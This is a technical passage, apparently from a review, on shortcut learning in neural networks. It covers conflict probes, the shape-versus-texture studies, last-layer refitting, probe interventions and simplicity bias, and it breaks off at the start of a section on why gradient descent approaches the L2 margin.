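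Suppose 80% of the training pictures are blue squares and the rest are red circles, and the experimenter shows the network a circle in an extremely deep blue. If the output drifts to the class frequencies, the network answers "square" and seems to have followed colour. If 80% of the training pictures were red circles instead, the same drift would produce "circle", and the network would seem to have followed shape. If the classes are equally common, the output stays near 50% for both deep red and deep blue. Changing the colour then makes almost no difference, so a network that relies entirely on colour at ordinary values appears to ignore it.

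Growth along a straight line and drift towards a constant are compatible because the two studies changed their inputs in different ways. Xu and colleagues made inputs increasingly large. Kang and colleagues rotated images, added noise or switched to drawings, and their theory covers only inputs of length 1 or less. Multiplying a numerical feature by ten is therefore more likely to produce steady growth, and giving a photograph an odd style is more likely to produce drift, but the experimenter has to check which occurs for a particular network and probe.

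### Controls for unfamiliar inputs

One check is to change a single feature at a time and include probes for which the features predict the same label. Along with the deep-blue circle, the experimenter shows a deep-red circle, for which shape and colour both predict +1. If the network gets the deep-red circle wrong, its answer to the deep-blue circle is weak evidence about either feature. If it labels both circles −1, drift towards a majority of squares explains the answers, while shape and ordinary reliance on colour do not.

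It also helps to test at several distances beyond the training range. Reliance on colour should show at small steps, whereas drift grows with distance. The clipped score *t* + 3*c*(*p*) gives different answers at (1, −1) and (10, −10), so no fixed weighting describes it. The steps should start close to the training range because a ReLU network is linear along every ray very far out. There, its crossover value may double when the proxy doubles, even if the network is strongly nonlinear near the data.

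The most direct control is to train two reference models with the same architecture and training settings as the network under study. One learns from data in which shape predicts the label and colour varies at random, and the other from data in which these roles are swapped. The experimenter then gives all three networks the same probes. In the *t*² example, a reference model that had learned only from *t* would also output about 5, so the experimenter would know to expect that output from a network that relies completely on the target. If both reference models give the same answer to a probe, that probe cannot show which feature the network relies on.

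The irrelevant feature should vary during the reference training, because Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a network can respond erratically when a dimension that was constant in training starts to vary. Dasgupta and colleagues kept colour constant in their zero-shot condition because they wanted to measure that disturbance. Reference models triple the amount of training, and they show only the two extremes, so they can't be used to predict exactly how a model that relies on a mixture of the features would behave.

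### Cats with elephant skin

To make shape and texture conflict in a photograph, researchers have to edit the image, so the test result depends on how well the editing works. The best-known experiment of this kind started a dispute that was still active in 2026.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the common belief that image classifiers recognise objects by their shape. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. But the networks had trained on photographs, so the unfamiliar kind of image could have caused their poor results.

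The researchers therefore made images that looked more like photographs. A style-transfer algorithm gave one object the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these images in 16 categories from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures. They used only source pictures that all four networks had classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons.

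| Observer | Shape answers, as a share of answers matching shape or texture |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that many of the images were hard to recognise for people and networks alike.

They also tested whether texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, had the right answer among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. They then repainted the photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The same kind of small-patch network, trained and tested on the repainted images, reached only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images gave the shape answer on 81% of the conflict images, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs.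 The architecture can therefore learn to follow either cue, and the training data had a large effect on which one it followed.

### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* raises several objections to the conflict images. Style transfer copies colours and fragments of outline along with the texture, so a "chair texture" contains pieces of chairs. The texture also covers both the object and the background, so it fills more of the image than the shape does. Wolff and Wolff had already shown how much the background matters by removing the texture there. The icons in the human experiments were silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to answer by shape.

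The experimenters weakened one feature at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories, to separate how much a network depends on a cue from how conspicuous the cue is. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons.

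| Share of original accuracy retained | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more from the fine shuffle than from smoothing, and the paper concludes that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that remained after the fine shuffle. As the paper acknowledges, part of that gain may come from practice, because some modern training methods also remove or disturb parts of images. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

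However, the fine (6 × 6) shuffle was a much stronger intervention than the smoothing. On the paper's scales, smoothing left about 52% of an image's texture, while the shuffle left about 18% of its shape. A network that depended equally on shape and texture could lose more accuracy from the shuffle because it removed more.

### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to put both interventions on one scale. They describe every image by a fixed set of measurements that does not come from any of the tested networks, and calculate how far apart the categories lie relative to the spread within each category. If *J* is that ratio, the damage done by an image transformation is

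damage = 1 − *J*(transformed images) / *J*(original images)

If a transformation halves the ratio, the damage is 0.5. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to weaken texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each at many strengths, and compared accuracy where the two transformations did similar damage. All five CNNs they tested retained less accuracy under blur than under warping. The researchers conclude that, for these transformations, the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

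Something other than matching may have reversed the earlier result, because the researchers also changed the transformations. They replaced the shuffle, which creates artificial edges between pieces, with a smooth warp, and the edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur. At one representative setting of each, before any matching, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy under the blur than under the warp. The blur also damages local shape, reducing one of the researchers' two shape measures to 57% of its original value, so a network that relied on fine edges would lose accuracy too.

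The damage scale shows how well the chosen measurements separate the categories, but a network may use information that those measurements miss. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the transformations, networks, images and measurements they used.

### Checking that each cue is recognisable

Kim and colleagues tested whether people and networks could recognise the cues in the conflict images. In a study with 88 participants, agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Geirhos and colleagues had checked that the networks recognised each source picture, but that doesn't guarantee that both cues remain recognisable once the pictures are combined.

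Restricting the answers hides the problem. When CNNs could choose any label they had trained on, their top answer matched the shape on 4% of the conflict images and the texture on 21%. When the scoring allowed only the preselected categories, these figures rose to 20% for shape and 30% for texture. Most of the apparent shape recognition therefore came from answers the networks would not otherwise have given.

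Kim and colleagues built an alternative benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images that show shape or texture in as pure a form as possible. People identify ten of its categories, such as hourglasses, mainly by shape, and ten others, such as brain coral, mainly by texture. For each cue, the score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct label in the network's ordered list of answers, so second place earns 1/2. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an almost neutral texture preference of 0.49 on this benchmark, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images.

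The two sets of images also give different results for adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny, deliberate changes to its input. Adversarial training significantly increased the preference for shape on the conflict images but had no significant effect on REFINED-BIAS. Kim and colleagues count this in favour of their benchmark because adversarial training is not meant to teach shape. However, their argument rests on that expectation, not on an independent measurement of what those networks use. Since the shape and texture images come from different categories, some of the difference between the shape and texture scores may also reflect how hard the categories are.

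### Why the measurements can disagree

A network can follow one cue when two conflict and still be accurate without that cue. For example, a model might score images as *t* + 3*p*, where *t* is shape and *p* is texture, and predict the positive class when the score is above zero. An ordinary positive image has *t* = *p* = 1 and scores 4. Removing texture leaves a score of 1 and removing shape leaves 3, so the answer is right either way and accuracy does not fall. But when the cues conflict, at *t* = 1 and *p* = −1, the score is −2 and the answer follows texture. Accuracy after suppression measures whether the remaining features are sufficient, not how much weight the suppressed feature had.

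| Method | What the experimenter does | What the score measures | Result for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Combines one object's shape with another's texture | Which cue decides the answer when they disagree | 78% texture |
| Suppression | Weakens one cue in an ordinary photograph | How well the network copes with what remains | Retains 28% of its accuracy after local shape disruption, 80% after smoothing |
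| Calibrated suppression | Weakens each cue until the categories are equally hard to separate | The same, with the damage roughly matched | Loses more accuracy under blur than under warping |
| Pure cues | Shows mainly one cue | How well the network recognises that cue alone | Texture preference of 0.49 |

The experiments give good evidence that ordinary ImageNet networks tend to classify style-transfer images by texture. It is still unclear which cue matters more in ordinary photographs, because the ranking changes with the transformation used. For a firmer answer, an experimenter can check that people and networks recognise both cues after mixing, give the cues equal areas of the image, and weaken each cue in at least two ways. Recording the network's scores as well as its answers would also reveal losses of confidence that don't show up in accuracy, such as the fall from 4 to 1 when the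 texture disappears.

### Refitting the last layer

Two further tests help show whether a network that labels a blue circle −1 has discarded the shape information or has kept it but given it too little weight.

| Status of shape in the network | Answers to circles and squares of neutral colour | Accuracy by shape after refitting the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the final activations | Chance | Chance |
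| Present, but with no weight in the answer | Chance | Above chance |
| In use, but outweighed by colour | Correct | Above chance |

The last layer of a classifier usually computes its answer as a weighted sum of the activations below it. Researchers can freeze the earlier layers and refit only this one on data where the proxy no longer predicts the label. According to *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), this is enough to make a network robust to spurious correlations. If so, a network that relies on the proxy has often learned the target as well, and mainly needs different weights in its last layer.

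In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) examine the method's assumption that the frozen layers contain enough information about all the features. They fine-tuned networks on photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appeared in almost half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones, so a patch was a reliable sign of a benign lesion. For the test, they inserted patches into malignant images. They later refitted the last layer of a ResNet-18 on data balanced across the groups.

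| Test images | Accuracy before refitting | Accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 92% | 81% |
| Benign, patch | 99% | 99% |
| Malignant, no patch | 57% | 75% |
| Malignant, patch | 37% | 51% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 14 percentage points after refitting, but this rise alone doesn't show that the network recovered the target feature. The network also became more accurate on malignant images without a patch and less accurate on benign ones without a patch, so it was answering "malignant" more often in general. Inserting a patch lowered accuracy on malignant images by 20 points before refitting and by 24 points afterwards. By this measure, the refitted network relied on the patch about as much as before.

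Le and colleagues also looked for individual units that responded to the patch. For each unit, they made a heat map of the image regions that influenced it and measured how much of the map overlapped with the patch. Switching off the units with more than 70% overlap and then refitting the last layer raised accuracy on the worst group to 56%. Other units responded to the patch in some images and to the lesion in others. Removing those units would discard information about the target along with the proxy, which helps explain why a new last layer could not fully separate the two.

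In another of their experiments, a ResNet-18 was trained only on images of land birds on land and water birds on water. When the backgrounds were swapped, it still classified 34% of the land birds and 22% of the water birds correctly. The network was almost always right on the original backgrounds, so if it had relied on the background alone, it would have been wrong on nearly all the swapped ones. The birds therefore had some influence, though the background usually outweighed them.

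Successful refitting does not show when the network acquired the target information. Le and colleagues started from networks trained on ImageNet, and these networks could have had features useful for recognizing lesions or birds before the new training began. A suitable control is to refit the last layer of the starting network on the same balanced data. If it does equally well, the later training added no information about the target that a linear layer can use.

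### Where the target gets lost

Refitting can also fail because the final layers have discarded something that earlier layers contained. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much different parts of a network contribute to the problem. They made two versions of each training set, a clean one in which the proxy did not predict the label and a skewed one in which it nearly always did. They trained networks in which some blocks of layers learned from clean data and the others from skewed data. They trained the networks side by side so every block had the same amount of training and could adapt gradually to its neighbours.

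Suppose a network trained entirely on clean data misclassifies 10% of clean test images, one trained entirely on skewed data misclassifies 50%, and one with early layers trained on skewed data and a last layer trained on clean data misclassifies 25%. Training the last layer on clean data removes 25 points of the 40-point increase in error. The other 15 points remain because the early layers no longer provide enough information about the target. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this remainder core feature forgetting. They use the reverse arrangement, with clean early layers and a skewed last layer, to measure how much the early layers encourage reliance on the proxy, which they call spurious feature encoding.

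The experiments covered four architectures and three kinds of proxy: a digit stamped on the corner of an image, the background behind a bird, and the link between gender and hair colour in photographs of faces. In networks pretrained on ImageNet, the shallow layers contributed most to encoding the proxy and the deep layers to forgetting the target. No single block accounted for the whole effect, and the contributions of individual blocks often did not add up to the total, so each layer's influence depends on the other layers.

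Even if refitting the last layer fails, the network may therefore have learned the target, with the information still present a few layers earlier. The best place to intervene also varied with the dataset and architecture, and Tsoy and Konstantinov doubt that one layer-by-layer remedy will work for all networks.

### Directions that carry information but do nothing

Activation probes, which seem to offer a quicker way to look for the target inside a network, can find information that the network had no reason to use, as Ravichander and colleagues showed with sentence tense. Researchers therefore often intervene by changing the activations along the direction that the probe found and checking whether the output changes. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that the probe may find a direction with no effect on the output even when the network does use the feature.

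Their explanation concerns probes that predict a number by linear regression. After rotating the activations so that their directions are uncorrelated, the weight that a probe gives to a direction *v* is

*w* = cov(*v*, target) / (var(*v*) + *λ*/*n*)

Here cov(*v*, target) measures how the activation along *v* varies with the target, var(*v*) is the variance of that activation, *n* is the number of examples and *λ* sets the penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets *λ* to zero. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.25 and 10, so the probe points mostly along the direction in which the activation barely varies. With *λ*/*n* = 0.1, the weights become about 0.24 and 0.01. The small covariance may be due to chance in the sample, or it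 may reflect real information about the target that later layers never use.

Emneby and colleagues tested whether the language model Llama-2-7B uses the direction that a birth-year probe finds, using 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. They fitted probes to predict birth year from the activations at a person's name. They then replaced the activation's component along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved towards that person's.

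| Direction | Squared error in reading the birth year | Squared error in the decade after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on the intervention itself | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The ordinary probe read the birth year most accurately, but intervening along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as leaving the model alone. Intervening along the penalised probe's direction roughly halved that error, although this probe read the birth year less accurately. Its direction was 26° from the one found by optimising the intervention, compared with 85° for the ordinary probe.

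Testing a probe on held-out data does not reliably show whether the model uses the direction the probe finds. The test would have helped with Llama-2-7B, where the ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out data while the penalised probe's barely changed. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence task, the ordinary probe remained about ten times as accurate as the penalised one on held-out data, even though its direction had almost no effect on the output.

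A failed intervention is weak evidence that a network ignores the target feature, because the probe may have picked the wrong direction. Emneby and colleagues recommend trying several penalties and choosing the one whose direction best controls the output, but even their best directions gave only partial control. Their language-model results also come from a single model, and their theory covers probes that predict numbers, whereas most activation probes predict categories.

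## Which features do networks prefer in controlled experiments?

Experiments on photographs rarely show why a network prefers one feature over another, because shape, texture and background differ in many ways at once. Several groups have therefore generated their own data, which lets them control each feature's predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the correct training label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input, regardless of how predictive it is. In these experiments, networks usually rely on the more available of two equally predictive features, and they sometimes do so even when it is less predictive.

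### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In some training sets, each shape had its own colour (triangles might be red and trapezoids orange), so both features gave the right label while texture varied independently. In others, each shape had its own texture, and colour varied independently. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and then fitted probes to the networks' activations to measure how much information they carried about each feature.

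The probes always identified one feature much more accurately than the other. When colour matched shape, they identified colour almost perfectly and shape much less accurately. When shape matched texture, they identified shape more accurately. In some layers of AlexNet, the less accurately identified feature was even harder to identify than in an untrained network, although it predicted the label perfectly.

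Untrained networks gave the same ranking. A network with random weights still passes on a lot of information about its input, and probes trained on its activations identified colour best, then shape, then texture. The feature that a network would prefer after training could therefore be predicted before training.

Activation probes don't measure reliance, so these results need support from conflict probes. Scimeca and colleagues provided that support by training a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, with ten random seeds each, on small pictures of simple shapes in which colour, scale, shape and orientation all agreed with the label. On pictures where the features disagreed, all three architectures followed colour nearly 100% of the time. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33% for the other features, the level expected for features they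 ignored. The ResNet-20 made some use of scale, less of shape and least of orientation. When the researchers left colour out of the features that matched the label, the networks favoured scale. In photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age.

To see whether complexity could explain the ranking, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest ResNet-20 that could learn each feature's labels with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 weights could not fully learn orientation. The networks preferred the features in the same order. A random ranking of four features would match this order one time in 24, so the agreement is suggestive. But these complexity estimates come from the same kind of network whose preferences they are meant to explain, so they may reflect what that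 architecture learns easily rather than a general property of the features.

Networks also preferred colour from many different starting weights. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks to use one feature, perturbed their weights, and retrained them on data where every feature predicted the same label. Networks that started near a colour solution kept using colour even after large perturbations. Those that started near a shape, scale or orientation solution moved towards colour as the perturbations grew. Shape solutions withstood larger perturbations than scale solutions, although networks had preferred scale to shape in ordinary training.

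Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured shape over texture, whereas Geirhos and colleagues found that ImageNet networks usually followed texture, so networks don't always prefer texture. The two results are compatible if the preference depends on how the images present the features. A single shape on a plain background is probably easier to extract than the outline of a cat in a cluttered room.

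### One cut or several

Colour and shape differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what makes one easier to learn. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built features whose complexity they could measure. Each example is a list of 50 numbers, called coordinates. In a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut at zero separates the classes. In a 5-slab coordinate, the classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four cuts, and a 7-slab coordinate takes six. The fewer cuts a feature needs, the simpler it is. Simplicity bias is the form of implicit bias that favours simple features.

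The main dataset had one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, any one of which was enough for perfect accuracy. Shah and colleagues rotated the data at random before training, so that no feature corresponded to a single input of the network.

They measured reliance with a randomisation test. For each test example, they replaced the linear coordinate with the one from another example chosen at random, and kept the label and the slab coordinates unchanged. About half the time, the new value comes from the other class, which makes the example a conflict probe. They then did the reverse, replacing all the slab coordinates and keeping the linear one. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation of the classes and 0.5 for guessing.

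| Coordinates replaced | Network using only the linear coordinate | Network using only the slabs | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5 | 1 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| All 49 slabs | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

A network can use the slabs and still have a perfect AUC after they are replaced. A model such as *t* + 3*p*, for example, would keep a perfect AUC with *t* replaced, but its scores would change. Shah and colleagues therefore compared the distribution of the networks' scores before and after the replacement and found it essentially identical, so the networks were relying almost entirely on the linear coordinate.

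The networks could have learned the slabs, because networks of the same kind, trained on the same number of examples, reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the linear coordinate. Even a network given 249 complex features relied only on the single linear one. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, for several activation functions and optimisers, and for initial weights from a tenth to ten times their usual size.

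The linear coordinate also had the advantage of a larger variance. In the paper's settings its variance is about 0.37, compared with 0.20 for a 5-slab coordinate, even though all the coordinates cover the same range and have the same gap between classes. A 7-slab coordinate also has a variance of about 0.20, so comparing 5-slab with 7-slab coordinates removes this difference. When Shah and colleagues trained networks on one 5-slab and many 7-slab coordinates, the networks again relied only on the simpler 5-slab coordinate. Networks can therefore favor a coordinate that needs fewer cuts even when it has no advantage in variance.

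A version with images gave the same result. Each image showed a handwritten digit above a small photograph, with zeros above cars in one class and ones above trucks in the other. Four standard image classifiers learned only the digits. Swapping the photographs left their AUC at 1.00, while swapping the digits lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.52. The photographs also contained plenty of usable information, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone. But they were somewhat harder to classify than the digits, so the two features were less evenly matched than the slabs.

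### When the easier feature is less reliable

In all these experiments the competing features were equally predictive, or nearly so, and a network lost little accuracy on ordinary test data by choosing the simpler one. Hermann and Lampinen also tested what happens when the easier feature is wrong more often. Each input was a list of 32 binary digits. The first 16 carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract. The other 16 carried a hard feature based on exclusive-or, an operation in which no input is informative by itself. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. They varied the predictivity of the easy feature from 50% to 100%, and measured reliance on each feature with a test set in which the other no longer predicted the label.

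When the easy feature predicted the label poorly, the network relied on the hard one, which shows that 256 training examples were enough to learn it. But once the easy feature's predictivity reached 80%, the network relied on it more than on the hard feature. The hard feature is still right more often when the two disagree, so following the easy one lowers accuracy even on new data from the same source as the training data.

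Activation probes on the last hidden layer reliably identified the hard feature only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. This differs from the experiment on sentence tense, where the networks kept information they didn't need. Refitting the last layer would probably not have recovered the hard feature here.

Shah and colleagues found a more extreme case. They made 10% of the linear coordinate's values uninformative, so a rule based on it alone could be at most 95% accurate. Each of the other 49 coordinates was a 7-slab that allowed perfect accuracy on its own. For each of six network sizes, they tried 180 combinations of training settings and kept the one that did best on validation data.

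| Measurement | Range across the six networks |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training data | 98.4% to 99.9% |
| Accuracy on new data | 94.0% to 94.9% |
| Accuracy on new data after replacing the linear coordinate | 49.7% to 49.8% |

The networks followed the partial proxy and memorised most of its exceptions. In this case, relying on the proxy does cause errors on an ordinary test set, but only at a rate of 5 to 6%. Someone who did not know that perfect accuracy was possible might attribute these errors to noisy labels.

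Copies of the network trained with different seeds relied on different features only when several features were equally simple. With a noisier version of the linear coordinate, all the copies relied on that coordinate and made the same mistakes, so combining ten of them left accuracy at about 75%. When every coordinate was a 5-slab, the copies relied on different coordinates, and combining ten of them raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

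### Making a feature larger without adding information

A linear feature is simpler than a slab, but two linear features can still differ in availability, meaning how easily a network picks them up. Hermann and colleagues designed their artificial data to separate availability from predictivity. They drew the target value *t* and the proxy value *p* from bell curves centred above zero for one class and below zero for the other. Moving the centres further from zero raises predictivity, because the sign then matches the label more often. A centre 1.28 standard deviations from zero gives a predictivity of 0.9.

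They then turned the two values into an input of 100 numbers:

*x* = *α*ₜ*t* **w**ₜ + *α*ₚ*p* **w**ₚ

Here **w**ₜ and **w**ₚ are random vectors of length 1, and the factors *α*ₜ and *α*ₚ are the features' amplification. Raising *α*ₚ to 64 makes the proxy's part of the input 64 times as large but adds no information, because a network could cancel the change by dividing the corresponding weights by 64. The best possible classifier therefore treats *t* and *p* the same whatever their amplification, and any change in a trained network's reliance must come from the way it learns.

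The researchers trained each network on 3,200 examples. The target's predictivity was always 0.9, while the proxy's ranged from just above 0.5 to 0.9. The standard network was eight layers deep, with 128 ReLU units per layer, and results were averaged over ten runs. The researchers scored the networks by shortcut bias, which is how much more a network relies on the proxy than the optimal classifier does.

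When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the proxy even when it was less predictive than the target. The pattern was similar when the researchers made the two features more or less correlated within each class.

Shortcut bias rose with network depth when the proxy's predictivity was 0.85 and its amplification was 64 times the target's. In a separate comparison with equally predictive features and 32-fold amplification, networks with even a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units showed a clear bias, while linear networks stayed close to the optimal classifier.

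Differences in scale could still influence which weighting of *t* and *p* a linear network reaches when the proxy is perfect, because no single weighting is best in that case. In these data *t* and *p* often disagree, so one weighting fits best.

Hermann and colleagues also varied availability through nesting. They passed the target's part of the input through a random network of one or more layers, so a classifier would have to undo those layers to recover the target. The proxy did not go through these layers, and both features had the same amplification. Shortcut bias increased with the number of layers. This extends the slab results, since nesting makes a feature harder to extract without changing its predictivity.

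### Object size, birds and faces

Enlarging a feature in an image is comparable to amplifying it. Hermann and colleagues generated pictures with a circle and a square at random positions. The circle's colour encoded the proxy value and the square's colour encoded the target value. When the two were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as its size increased relative to the square. When the circle had four times the area, the network over-relied on it even if it was less predictive than the square. The researchers suggest that this may be why classifiers so often use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

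The researchers tested the idea on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenes of land or water. The type of bird agreed with the label in 99% of training images, and the researchers varied how often the background agreed with it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell on images where they conflicted. Both changes were much larger than they would be for an optimal classifier. The same thing happened with CelebA faces, where the target label was "attractive" and the proxy was whether the person was smiling.

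Hermann and colleagues infer from this gap that the proxies are more available than the targets. But that inference depends on using the optimal classifier as the standard of comparison. The optimal classifier is presumably given the type of bird in each image, whereas the network had to learn to recognise birds from about 1,200 images. If the network could identify the type of bird in only 80% of new images, a background that was right 95% of the time would be a better predictor, and relying heavily on it would be a sensible way to make up for poor bird recognition.

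Changing the images directly gives better evidence. The network classified more of the conflicting images by the bird when the researchers trained it on images with larger birds. Masking parts of the background in the training images, removing its colour, blurring it or adding noise to it also made the network rely more on the bird. The researchers trained at least 500 networks for each type of change, and they saw similar effects when they trained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

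These changes isolate availability less well than amplification does, because they can also remove information. When most of the background is masked, a lake may be hard to tell from a field, so the background becomes less predictive in practice as well as less available. A larger bird also shows more detail, which helps the network recognise it. The experiments show that these properties of the background matter, but not how much of the effect is due to availability alone.

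### Which properties predict the winner

The experiments differ in how well they isolate the property that seems to decide the contest.

| Winner | Loser | What was equal | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified linear feature | Unamplified linear feature | Predictivity (in some runs), complexity | Nothing |
| 5-slab coordinate | 7-slab coordinates | Predictivity, range, gap, variance | Width of the bands |
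| Linear coordinate | 5-slab coordinates | Predictivity, range, gap | Variance |
| Large circle | Small square | Predictivity | Outline |
| Colour | Shape | Predictivity, number of values | Complexity, ease of decoding, pixels affected |
| Background | Bird | Neither area nor complexity | Area, colour, detail, ease of recognition |

The evidence for scale is the clearest, because amplifying a feature changes nothing else. The evidence for simplicity is nearly as clear, since networks relied on the 5-slab coordinate even though it had no advantage in variance. Area clearly matters in the circle-and-square pictures, but in photographs it varies together with colour and detail. None of the experiments traded scale off against simplicity, for instance by amplifying a 7-slab coordinate until networks relied on it instead of a linear one, so they don't show how much of one it takes to offset the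 other.

In every case Hermann and Lampinen measured, networks also preferred the feature that was easier to decode from the untrained network, including when the linear feature competed with the exclusive-or feature. But no experiment varied ease of decoding alone. Simple or large features are probably also easy to decode through random weights, so ease of decoding may cause the preference or just accompany it.

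An experiment by Shah and colleagues comes closest to separating the two. They first trained a network to classify by 7-slab coordinates, so it could already use the harder features. They then blended its weights in varying proportions with those of a random network and continued training on data that also contained a linear coordinate. Networks with up to half of their weights from the slab network ended up relying only on the linear coordinate. Those with a larger share still relied on the slabs, but much less than before, and even the unblended slab network came to rely partly on the linear coordinate. Being able to use a harder feature at the start can therefore help a network keep some reliance on it, but does not stop the network from shifting toward a simpler one.

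Training time is a further confound. Networks may prefer simple and large features because they learn them first, and once those features have reduced the error, little error remains to drive the learning of others. Shah and colleagues usually stopped training when the loss fell below 0.01, and Hermann and colleagues trained their standard networks for 100 passes through the data. Neither study shows whether much longer training would shift some reliance to the less preferred feature.

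It is also unclear how to apply these measures outside artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that work on simplicity bias has relied on partly synthetic datasets because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. For example, nobody can count the cuts needed to separate photographs of waterbirds from photographs of landbirds. Decodability is easier to measure because it requires only an untrained network and images labelled for both features. Hermann and Lampinen suggest it as an easy way to predict which features a network might use, but the prediction still needs to be checked with conflict probes after training.

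## Why does training pick one feature when both fit the data?

In the controlled experiments, making a feature larger increased a network's reliance on it. For a linear model, we can derive this effect exactly, and its strength depends on the training procedure.

### Two training points, many classifiers

Suppose a model receives two inputs, the target *t* and the proxy multiplied by three. In training *t* = *p* = *y*, where the label *y* is +1 or −1, so the data contain only two distinct points: (1, 3) with label +1 and (−1, −3) with label −1. The model gives weight *w*₁ to the first input and *w*₂ to the second:

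*s* = *w*₁*t* + 3*w*₂*p*

The classifier outputs the sign of *s*. As with the coloured shapes, many classifiers fit the data. Here, any classifier fits if *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ is positive.

The theory of implicit bias compares such classifiers by their margins. The product *ys* is positive when an answer is right, and it grows as the example moves away from the decision boundary. Doubling every weight also doubles *ys* without changing any answer, so the definition divides by the size of the weights:

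margin = (smallest *ys* in the training data) / (size of the weights)

The maximum-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that give every training example a *ys* of at least 1. The smallest such weight is 1 for the target alone but only 1/3 for the proxy alone, because the proxy's input is three times as large.

The result depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of the weights. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value.

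With the L2 norm fixed at 1, *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ is largest when the weights point in the same direction as (1, 3). The score is then proportional to *t* + 9*p*, because the factor of three makes the proxy's weight three times as large and then multiplies that weight. With the L1 norm fixed, making one weight larger means making the other smaller by the same amount. A unit of *w*₁ adds 1 to *ys* and a unit of *w*₂ adds 3, so all the weight goes to the proxy. With the L∞ norm fixed, each weight can reach its limit without restricting the other, so both do, which gives *t* + 3*p*.

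| Norm | Weights, up to scale | Score, up to scale | Crossover value | Training procedure that approaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (1, 3) | *t* + 9*p* | 9 | Gradient descent |
| L1 | (0, 1) | *p* | None | Coordinate descent, gradient descent on diagonal linear networks |
| L∞ | (1, 1) | *t* + 3*p* | 3 | Sign-based methods |

All three models output −1 on the conflict probe *t* = 1, *p* = −1. The L∞ model's output has changed by *t* = 5 and the L2 model's by *t* = 10, but the L1 model follows the proxy however large *t* becomes. If the proxy's input is *α* times the target's, with *α* above 1, the crossover value of *t* is *α*² for L2 and *α* for L∞. For a perfect proxy amplified 64 times, these values are 4,096 and 64.

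### Why gradient descent approaches the L2 margin

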